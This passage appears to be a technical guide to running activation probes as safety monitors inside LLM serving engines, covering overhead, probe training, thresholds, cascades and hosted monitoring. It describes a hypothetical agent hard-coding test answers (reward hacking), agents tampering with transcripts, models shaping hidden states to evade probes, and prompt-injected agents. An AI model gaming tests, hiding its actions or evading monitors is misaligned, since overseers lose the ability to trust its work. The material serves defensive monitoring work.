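| DMI-Lib in vLLM | Copies hidden states from all layers to main memory | About 6% on average under moderate load | 4 to 14 billion | Yu and colleagues |
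| *vLLM-Lens* | Returns one layer to the client | About 20% slower | 30 billion | *vLLM-Lens* |
| Python hook in vLLM, graphs off | Runs a probe | 51% to 65% of throughput | 4 billion | Zhang and colleagues |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and loads, but the tests show the same causes of slow capture. Yu and colleagues found an early version of vLLM Hook unusable even at one request per second, where the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as normal to appear. That version stopped the model at every hook to copy data to main memory, and it prevented graph replay. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since built capture into the CUDA graphs. In *vLLM Hook v1*, they claim a small overhead in decode but give no figure. Their examples include a probe that reads the last prompt token before an AI agent acts and estimates whether the agent's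 next action will follow a malicious instruction from a tool's output.

Blum and colleagues' OrigaMI can switch a monitor on or off for each request, which is useful for a host with many customers. A provider could run the hospital's probe only on the hospital's traffic, even on a shared server. Blum and colleagues measured no overhead from installed but inactive monitors.

### Where to run the probe

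The probe can run inside the engine, in a separate process on the same machine, or on another machine that receives the hidden states over a network. These options differ mainly in how much data has to move.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, whose hidden states have 8,192 entries of 16 bits each. For a server that processes 5,000 tokens a second, the traffic adds up as follows:

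| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit probe score | 4 bytes | 20 KB | 1.7 GB |
| Hidden states from one layer | 16 KB | 82 MB | 7.1 TB |
| Hidden states from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 6.6 GB | 566 TB |

The probe itself adds very little computation. Counting both additions and multiplications, a linear probe needs roughly 16,000 operations per token against the model's 140 billion, or about one part in 8.5 million. Even a probe on every layer would add only one part in 107,000. LMSM's measured overhead of up to 3.6% is much higher because it also spends time copying data and keeping records. That work stays nearly constant as models grow. With a probe policy of the same structure, Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters kept 98.6% to 99.4% of their throughput.

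A monitor that runs **inside the engine** only needs to send scores off the GPU, and it can stop a reply before the user sees any of it. LMSM holds back the whole reply until generation ends. In one configuration it decides after the 64th generated token, which cut the share of harmful prompts that succeeded on Qwen3-4B from 39.4% to 3.3% but raised false refusals of harmless prompts from 0.8% to 3.1%. A reply that ends before the 64th token never reaches the check, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to release or refuse it.

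An outside firm whose linear probe runs in the engine only has to deliver 8,192 weights, a bias, a layer number and a rule for combining scores. More elaborate probes require running the firm's code in the program that serves every customer, where a crash could take down the service. They can also be slow if part of the work happens off the GPU. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors read features from a transcoder, a network that rewrites activations in a more interpretable form. When the CPU computed those features, throughput fell to 22% of normal.

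**A separate process on the same machine** lets the firm restart or replace its probe without touching the engine, and the hidden states stay on the host's hardware. DMI-Lib's method suits this arrangement. A GPU kernel copies hidden states into a reserved block of GPU memory, and a program on the main processor collects them while the model keeps running. To block a reply, though, the engine has to wait for the other process to return its result.

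The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast hidden states can be copied out. In a test with prompts only, which produce hidden states fastest, Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 13% to 32% with a small set of hooks, and 575% to 726% with all 325 hooks, including attention patterns. Under such a load, DMI-Lib lets the operator choose whether to slow the model down until every record is out or keep it at full speed and stop recording some requests. Missing a few requests may be acceptable in research, but at the hospital it would leave some patients unmonitored at the busiest times of day.

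**Export over a network** gives a third party the most freedom, but the network has to carry the data. One layer at 82 MB a second needs 0.66 gigabits a second, well within what a data centre's network can carry, while all 80 layers need 52 gigabits a second. vLLM's connectors make export possible without changes to the engine's core. yubofredwang (2026), in *Replace worker extension with extract_hidden_states KV connector*, wrote one that sends hidden states to Mooncake, a system for moving cached model data between machines. If the monitor is to block a reply, the reply has to wait for a trip across the network. The hidden states of patients' messages also need protection, as the messages do.

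Scoring hidden states inside the engine is the best default for a monitor that must stop harmful replies, since it moves the least data and gives the fastest result. Exporting them makes more sense for a limited period while the firm is still choosing layers and training probes.

### Collecting three billion hidden states from Kimi K2 Thinking

The largest published example of collecting hidden states from a serving engine comes from Goodfire. To train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, the company needed hidden states from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, and ten such machines finished the job in about six hours.

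The modified engine copies each batch of hidden states to a spare area of GPU memory, which takes very little time because the data stay on the same chip. It then adds a short note to a queue, recording where the copy is and which tokens it covers. A second program thread reads the note, waits for the copy to finish and moves the data to main memory. A third separates the batch into individual texts, restores the order of chunks, compresses the result and writes it to disk, so the model never waits for the disk. The full collection took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

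Goodfire avoided two of the obstacles described above. It took the hidden states after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it had nothing to reassemble. It also ran only finished texts through the model, so every token went through prefill and the engine didn't need CUDA graphs. The same method would work for replaying recorded conversations through one's own copy of a model. A monitor on live traffic also has to cover decode, so Goodfire's speed doesn't show how much overhead such a monitor would add.

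### What changes with Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, violates several assumptions built into both engines and their monitors. Only 24 of its 93 attention layers keep keys and values for every token. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps one block of numbers per conversation and overwrites it at each token.

This changes how prefix caching affects a monitor. Stored keys and values let an engine resume from any token they cover, but the engine can't recover an earlier state once it has been overwritten. LMSYS says that SGLang therefore saves copies of the state at a few points and resumes from the nearest one. Suppose a new request shares its first 1,000 tokens with an old one and the last saved copy is at token 768. The engine computes tokens 769 to 1,000 again, and the hook delivers their hidden states a second time. A monitor that adds up scores would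 count those tokens twice, so it has to index each score by its token's position.

Kimi K3 also changes how information passes between layers. In addition to the single running vector that a probe normally reads, K3 uses **attention residuals**, which store the output of every attention layer and combine the stored outputs for each block of layers. SGLang's usual connections between layers didn't fit this design, so LMSYS had to write special code. The vector between two layers may no longer hold everything the earlier layers computed. A probe's builders would have to test several points in the model again, including the combined outputs, instead of reusing the position that worked for K2.

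LMSYS also recommends different hardware arrangements for the two phases. For prefill, it divides the 93 layers into eight stages of about 12 layers each, so each layer is on only one stage. Other machines handle decode and split the model differently. A monitor for K3 would need one hook on the prefill stage that holds the layer it reads and another on the decode machines, and it would need to combine their results for each conversation.

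A host that serves Kimi K3 may already have a way to collect the model's hidden states. Baseten points out that training a draft model for K3 requires hidden states from K3 itself, collected from a fast, running server. A customer who wants a probe can start by asking the host how it collects them.

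## Training a probe and setting its alarm threshold

Once a host can deliver the right hidden states, turning them into an alarm takes little computing. McKenzie and colleagues collected hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B on two large GPUs, then trained their probes in at most two hours on a single GPU. It is harder to decide what to label, what to test on and how many false alarms to accept.

### Defining the behaviour and labelling examples

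A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the definition of what it should detect has to be clear enough to classify doubtful cases before anyone labels them. "Medical risk" is too vague for the hospital. "A wrong answer could cause serious injury" is better, but the hospital must still decide whether this covers a nurse who asks for the lethal dose of a drug in order to stay well below it.

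The definition must also specify which text the probe judges. Kramár and colleagues train only on what users send to Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its classifiers judge each reply together with the request, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own.

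Harmless training examples need to be chosen as carefully as harmful ones. If every attack in the training set is about computer security and every harmless text is about something else, the probe can succeed by detecting the topic. Kramár and colleagues therefore include "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The hospital could use routine conversations about doses for the same purpose.

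Few organisations have enough real examples of harm, so many ask a language model to write some. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the stakes were too easy to tell from a few words in the first results. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for each, varying the language, length and tone. They dropped messages with middling stakes ratings and removed those whose stakes a simple word-counting classifier could identify. Some telltale words still remained. The finished probe flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but no longer flagged it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

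GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the results partly measure agreement with how GPT-4o classifies high stakes. Human annotators broadly agreed with its labels in spot checks. A hospital should still have clinicians label its test set, since a labelling mistake affects every later decision.

Near-copies of the same example must not appear in both the training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by inserting short attack requests into large amounts of code. Of the 2,147 prompts, 1,711 used requests that also occurred in the training data, so they removed those prompts and tested on the remaining 436.

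### Choosing a layer and fitting the weights

The builder chooses a layer by training the same simple probe on several layers and comparing the results on examples held back from training. McKenzie and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which tests the probe on each fifth of the data in turn after training it on the rest. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined.

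Other teams settled on different depths. Kramár and colleagues read the layer halfway up the model. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75% of the way up worked best in a version of GPT-4o (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, and their probe missed more attacks whenever it used fewer layers. A published layer number is therefore only a starting point. An all-layer probe reads so much data that it is best run inside the serving engine.

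Fitting starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the **cross-entropy loss**. For an example with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) to which the probe gives the score p,

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A score of 0.90 costs 0.11 if the example is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Each training step moves the weights against the error:

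w ← w − η(p − y)h  and  b ← b − η(p − y)

where η is a small step size. Take the toy probe with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, which gave a score of 0.90 to the hidden state h = (1.2, −0.6, 0.4). Suppose this example is in fact harmless and η is 0.1. The weights become about (1.89, −0.95, 0.46), the bias becomes −1.09, and the score for the same hidden state falls to 0.87. Training repeats this over all the examples many times. A probe with 8,192 weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance, so builders usually add a penalty for large weights and check the loss on held-back data.

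More complex probes can learn quite different weights from different random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the one that scored best on separate validation data. For the median design, this lowered the error score by 0.003 compared with a typical run. Replacing the averaging linear probe with the best design lowered it by 0.039, so the method of combining tokens deserves more effort than repeated training.

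### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a raw score of −2, and a document contains one harmful passage of ten tokens that each score 8. In a text of 20 tokens, the average is 3 and the sigmoid gives 0.95. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same passage, the average is

((990 × −2) + (10 × 8)) / 1,000 = −1.9

and the final score is 0.13. The probe has recognised all ten harmful tokens in both texts, but in the longer one the average hides them.

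Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but one harmless token with an unusually high score of 8 then sets off the alarm. A **rolling window** averages each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. If the other nine tokens in the harmless token's window each score −2, the window's average is −1.

An **attention probe** learns how much weight each token deserves. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

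score = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

Suppose q · h is 3 higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones. Each harmful token then gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one, which is enough in a short text but not among 100,000 other tokens. With a bias of zero, the four methods give these final scores:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Attention | Ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
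| 20 tokens, 10 harmful | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 tokens, 10 harmful | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one with a freak score | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in tests with very long prompts. They surrounded requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts. The best practical design, which they selected for further tests, uses attention inside ten-token windows:

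| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the newest token, so it behaves much like a maximum. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training on long prompts worked well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

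These figures probably make linear probes look worse than they are. On twelve public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a linear method from earlier research. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. But those settings can't explain why the ordinary attention probe failed on long prompts, because the researchers had tuned them for probes of that kind.

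McKenzie and colleagues found a different ranking with texts of at most about 4,000 tokens. Averaging and attention worked better than the maximum or a rolling window, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it. But even their attention probe scored a request for help with harassing people lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary. The hospital could start with an average or an attention probe for short messages, and test a rolling window before it lets patients attach long medical records.

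A monitor that can interrupt a reply must judge unfinished text. The labels in Cunningham and colleagues' data apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with fifty harmless tokens. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those tokens as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens to get a value z, and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z). If z is −2 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful passage, a position in the opening counts less than a hundredth as much as one in the passage. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the loss on any passage with a mistakenly high score, which would wrongly cut off a reply. Averaging and weighting together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the server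 has to store only one number per conversation.

### Testing on data unlike the training data

Live traffic will differ from the training set in ways the set's builder didn't foresee, so the test set should differ from the training set too. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-4o's messages and tested it on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, posts about mental health and requests that use tools. Its average AUROC was above 0.91. Adding just 32 labelled examples similar to the test data improved the probe further, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

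Half of those examples were high-stakes, and finding 16 such conversations can take a lot of reading. If 20 of the hospital's 10,000 daily conversations are dangerous, clinicians would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen ones to find 16. They can find them sooner by reading the conversations with the highest probe scores. The hospital should use conversations found this way only for training, because a test set built from them would leave out the dangerous ones that the probe misses.

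A probe that catches most attacks of one kind can miss many of another. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 21% of the disguised ones. One of the researchers' probes had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't support their statement that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but they do support their more modest claim of similar accuracy at a tiny fraction of the cost.

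*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) found that models can sometimes alter their hidden states so that probes miss them.

### Setting the threshold

The most direct method is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and set the threshold to match. The operator scores 10,000 harmless conversations that the probe has never seen and sorts the scores. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator puts the threshold just below the 100th highest score. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several classifiers this way, so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

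Confirming that a false-positive rate is very low takes a large sample. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. An operator who wants to show that the rate is below 0.05% therefore needs at least 6,000 harmless conversations, and more if any of them sets off the alarm.

Another method puts a price on each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Suppose a high threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary requests and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one flags 2% and misses 10%:

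high threshold: (50 × 0.002) + (5 × 0.20) = 1.1

low threshold: (50 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.10) = 1.5

The high threshold is the better choice even though it misses twice as many attacks. The researchers also include hard negatives in their final test, with a weight of only 2, because they consider occasional false alarms on such requests acceptable. A hospital that only asks a nurse to look at flagged conversations should give missed cases far more weight than the researchers do.

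A probe's score overstates the chance of harm when harmful sessions are rarer in live traffic than in the training set. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and 90% of those scoring 0.90 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one live session in 10,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09%. The operator can still use the score to rank sessions, but must set the threshold from measured error rates.

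Before letting an alarm block anyone, the operator should run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its results. This gives a better estimate of how many alarms to expect than a public dataset can. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a trial for a month with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why rare harms need a second stage

Suppose a host serves 1 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The probe flags 90 harmful sessions. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, or about 50,000. The share of flags that are real, known as **precision**, is

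precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Here it is 0.18%, or one real case in about 556 flags. If a person needs five minutes for each, the day's flags would occupy about 520 people working eight-hour shifts.

The probe would lose most of its recall if the threshold were raised enough to cut false flags to 500. That would require a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and McKenzie and colleagues' best probe already had only 43% recall at 1%.

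A **cascade** keeps the low threshold and passes every flagged session to a more accurate reviewer, usually a language model. Suppose the reviewer keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.18% |
| Probe, then reviewer | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |
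| Reviewer alone, on all sessions | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

About one flag in seven now marks a harmful session, and six people can check all the flags. Without the probe, the reviewer would catch about nine more harmful sessions, but it would read 20 times as many sessions and leave 20 times as many false flags. The cascade also uses almost 20 times less computation than the reviewer alone. McKenzie and colleagues' probes need only about a millionth as much computation as a medium-sized language-model monitor, so nearly all of the cascade's computation goes to the reviewer reading 5% of the traffic.

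The reviewer can't recover the ten sessions that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be as low as the reviewer's capacity allows. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged sessions as on ordinary ones, but the harmless sessions that a probe flags tend to be the confusing ones. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of hard negatives. At 14%, the reviewer in this example would leave about 7,000 false flags instead of 500. The reviewer's accuracy should therefore be measured on sessions the probe has flagged.

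### Cascades in use

Anthropic's cascade has flag rates close to those in the example. In the month-long trial, a linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic (55,000 per million queries) to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% (500 per million). Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those refusals would have been wrong.

The system decides by adding the raw scores from the probe and the reviewing classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, which counts as harmless if the threshold is zero. Combining the scores helps because the probe and classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, a probe and a small classifier together missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each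 pair on the same attacks they used for this comparison, which may make the results look better than they should, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran text classifiers on all traffic. This added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The new cascade uses about one-fortieth as much computation as a single text classifier that reads every exchange. The probe accounts for only part of the improvement. An intermediate version with two text classifiers refused 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the final system, but needed about eight times as much computation.

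Cunningham and colleagues also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe. The final system's rate is lower, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and a language model reviews those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing 8% of requests, the combined system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Some versions beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and many overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

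McKenzie and colleagues also send uncertain cases to the reviewer, but they define these as the cases closest to the median probe score. That works in their test because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two groups. On the host with 100 harmful sessions in a million, the median session is an ordinary harmless one, so this rule would send the reviewer sessions that raise no doubt. A live cascade needs fixed score thresholds to select the uncertain cases.

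### Asking the model a question before probing it

Tillman and Mossing tested **prompted probing**, which takes more compute and could serve as a reviewer. The software adds a question to the finished conversation, such as whether it contains violence, and runs the model on the result. A linear probe then reads the hidden state of the last token. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that position.

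The tests covered harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and they did at least as well as ordinary last-token probes when the test data were in other languages or had a different chat format. With enough examples, even ordinary probes could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, and all the probes were much better than the model at spotting false answers.

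Asking the question requires another pass through the large model. When there are several things to check, putting the questions after the conversation reduces the computation, because the model processes the conversation only once. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and ten questions of 40 tokens each, the total is 1,400 tokens. If each question came before the conversation, the model would have to process the conversation ten times, for a total of 10,400 tokens. An outside firm that replays transcripts through its own copy of the model already runs one pass, so a question at the end would add little computation.

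Tillman and Mossing also tried a sparse autoencoder, which represented each hidden state as 512,000 features. They took the highest value of each feature across all tokens and trained a linear probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. This method avoids a second pass through the model, and with enough examples it usually beat a plain probe on the last token. But it required training the autoencoder on about 144 billion tokens, and it generalised worse than the plain probe in two of the four tests on unfamiliar languages or formats.

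Taking the highest value of each entry in the raw hidden states did not help. This doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues' results with rolling windows, because their probe scores each token before taking a maximum.

The comparison leaves out a common alternative, a smaller language model trained as a monitor. Tillman and Mossing mention that one such model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence. Anyone considering prompted probing as a reviewer should test it against such a model.

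### Rules that other people can write and share

A conventional phishing probe gives one number and no reason for it, and changing what it detects means labelling new examples and training again. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose detecting smaller elements of behaviour and combining them with logical rules. Their 23 elements include creating content, making threats, discussing taxation and telling someone to click or enter something. Their rule for phishing is:

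create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

To build a detector, the operator needs a few hundred short example sentences for each element. Software prompts the model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and records its activations as it writes. A small neural network then learns to estimate the probability that each element is present in each short stretch of text. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the rules count an element as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. When a rule matches, the system can stop the model or replace its answer, and the operator can see which words triggered which element.

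The example sentences and rules are plain text, so organisations can share them as security teams share rules for detecting malicious software. Each host runs the sentences through its own model and trains its own detector. The detector uses the outputs of attention modules across several layers instead of the hidden states between layers that ordinary probes use, so a host with hooks for ordinary probes would need to add others.

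The hospital could write a rule that alerts a nurse if the model recommends a dose AND the patient is a child AND the model does NOT refer the family to a doctor. The hospital could later remove the referral exception just by editing the rule, but extending the rule to pregnant patients would require example sentences for the new element and a retrained detector.

In tests on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained on whole misuse categories had a similar AUROC of 0.97, but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token.

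GPT-4.1 wrote both the example sentences and the test conversations, so real misuse may be harder to detect. For several categories, Rozenfeld and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero on 500 harmless conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The rate was 0.8% in one collection of everyday conversations and 8.8% in another. A rate of 8.8% would give the host with a million sessions a day 88,000 false flags, more than the probe in the earlier example would, so GAVEL needs a reviewer too.

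Some rules are broad enough to explain false alarms of this kind. The rule against election propaganda requires only that the model create content and that the topic be electoral politics, so it also covers helping a student with an essay on voting systems. A person reading the rule can spot this problem and propose another condition, but could not do so by reading the 8,192 weights of a linear probe.

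## Monitoring an open-weight model at an inference provider

An outside firm can build a probe for an open-weight model on its own, but it needs the company serving the model to run the probe on live traffic. Under an arrangement that began in October 2026, Goodfire writes the monitors and the inference provider Baseten runs them. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of open-weight models, is also a partner.

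### One request under an outside firm's monitor

Suppose the hospital's software team uses an agent built on Kimi K3 to repair a calculator for children's drug doses. The agent can edit the code and run ten tests. It can't find the error, so it writes the ten expected answers directly into the program. Every test passes, but the calculator still gives wrong doses for children the tests don't cover. This is **reward hacking**, or scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task. The hospital wants to catch such behavior, so it asks its host to install an outside firm's probe.

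The firm trains the probe before it sees any of the hospital's traffic. It runs K3 on its own examples and collects the hidden states. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB at four bits each, so the weights alone need 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A small firm will probably rent those machines, perhaps from the same host. The firm then gives the host the finished probe and a threshold.

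This work takes time, and a new model may run without a monitor until the firm finishes. Baseten could offer K3 on its release day because Moonshot AI had shared the weights early, but Goodfire's monitors for Baseten came later. A host that wants to monitor a model from its first day has to arrange early access for the firm building the monitor too.

When the agent's request arrives, K3 computes its hidden states as usual and the probe scores them inside the serving engine, so they can stay on the host's machines. The hospital receives the agent's reply and, after an alarm, a short record with the session number, the behaviour and the score. The outside firm may receive nothing, and then it can't tell whether its probe is failing. The contract should at least give it the number of alarms and the reviewers' verdicts.

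The hospital and the host also have to agree on what happens after an alarm. If the host only logs it, the agent carries on working and a programmer reads the session before anyone uses the calculator. Logging is enough here because the false result does no harm until the hospital installs the program. If the agent were about to delete patients' records, the host would have to refuse the command or hold it until a reviewer approved it, and a false alarm would then interrupt real work.

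A reviewer needs the text of the session, but some hosts agree by contract not to keep it. In November 2026 Baseten announced that customers of Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, could use its service to run Kimi K3 and other open models. The service stores no prompts or responses. A probe can still work under those terms because it scores hidden states while they are in memory. A language model can also review the session if it does so immediately. But a person who tries to review it an hour later won't find the text at the host. For that review, the hospital would have to keep its own transcripts and match them to the session numbers in the alerts, or allow the host to keep only flagged sessions.

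The Foundry announcement mentions built-in security and governance, and controls that let an administrator restrict particular models. It doesn't mention Goodfire's monitors. A customer who reaches Baseten through another company should therefore ask whether the monitors cover that route and which company will receive alerts.

### Choosing the behaviours

A host may want to detect customers who misuse the model, for example to write malicious software, while a customer such as a hospital may want to detect when the model misbehaves while working for it. An alert about reward hacking should go to the hospital, which can repair the damage, but an alert about a customer's cyberattack should not go to that customer. One installation can run probes for both purposes, but it needs separate rules for who sees the results.

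Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that the Japanese company Rakuten needed to detect personal information in its AI agents' traffic. The probes read sparse autoencoder features instead of raw hidden states. Goodfire found that they generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. They also performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost.

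An outside firm often has no right to train on customers' conversations, so success on real data after training on synthetic data is especially useful to it. The result may not hold for every behaviour. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder probes sometimes generalised worse than plain ones, and personal information is easier to define than reward hacking. A phone number is personal information whatever the agent was trying to do with it, while copying a known solution may be cheating in an examination but good practice at work.

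Customers could also build their own detectors from features that the firm has already labelled. Goodfire tried this on its earlier Ember platform, using a small decision tree to classify the sentiment of financial text. The tree used three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and reached 75% accuracy with little tuning. Such a classifier is easy to inspect, but it would need to be much more accurate before a host could let it block replies.

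### The study of reward hacking

Goodfire published the research behind its reward-hacking probes, *Models know when they're reward hacking*, in September 2026. The paper covers three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), depending on the model and benchmark.

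These rates depend heavily on what counts as hacking. Goodfire gives three typical signs: the model recognises that it is in an evaluation, reasons about hidden tests, or copies a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. Copying breaks the instructions. But a model can notice that it is being tested and still do the work honestly, and a programmer who thinks about which cases a hidden test might cover is often being careful. If either of the first two signs is enough for a positive label, the rates include some rollouts without any cheating. The hospital can't use these rates to predict what its own agents will do, because its ordinary work isn't a benchmark with a known solution.

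To find a signal inside the models, Goodfire used a **difference in means**. The researchers took simple synthetic code examples, averaged the hidden states for each of two classes, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean(h for hacking) − mean(h for honest work)

Suppose each hidden state in a toy model has two numbers, and the hidden states average (1.0, 0.4) for hacking examples and (0.2, 0.6) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the hacking average gives w = (0.8, −0.2). A new hidden state h = (0.9, 0.1) gives w · h = 0.70, while h = (0.1, 0.7) gives −0.06, so the first looks much more like hacking.

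The method involves no repeated fitting, but it picks up every consistent difference between the two classes. If the hacking examples all happened to be shorter, w would partly measure length. Testing the signal on very different text can expose this kind of error. Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated the signal most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test, and another described an image-translation system that hid information in a nearly imperceptible signal and recovered it later. Neither passage resembles a short program written to pass a test, so the signal seems to track the idea of gaming a measure rather than some feature of the synthetic code.

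The same check reveals a possible source of false alarms. K3 wasn't cheating when it read about computer manufacturers. A signal that responds to descriptions of cheating may also respond when a user asks for an essay on the subject, or when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it. Tests of such a probe should include both cases among the harmless sessions. For the dose calculator, the most useful comparison would be between an agent that writes in the expected answers and one that reports that the tests contain the answers but doesn't use them, because the two transcripts would share most of their vocabulary.

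Goodfire also reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases missed by language models monitoring the written reasoning. This comparison shows less about hidden knowledge than the study's title suggests because, by Gao's argument, a stronger text monitor might have found some of the same cases. That matters little to a host with millions of sessions if the probe finds those cases more cheaply.

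Monitoring at the host also helps when agents try to hide what they did. According to Goodfire, agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An agent that edits a log afterwards can deceive a reviewer who relies on that log, but it can't change a score that the host has already computed and stored where the agent has no access.

There is also too much text for people to review all of it. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be almost a trillion tokens, and agents' transcripts can be far longer.

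Goodfire suggests using its probes during training as well as after it. An alarm could pause a run or lead engineers to a task that the model can pass only by cheating. On 5 November the company presented a method that uses probe signals in the reward. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes a test in which models solved maths puzzles and were told not to open a file containing the answers. Under ordinary training they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this behaviour and claims that cheating fell sharply.

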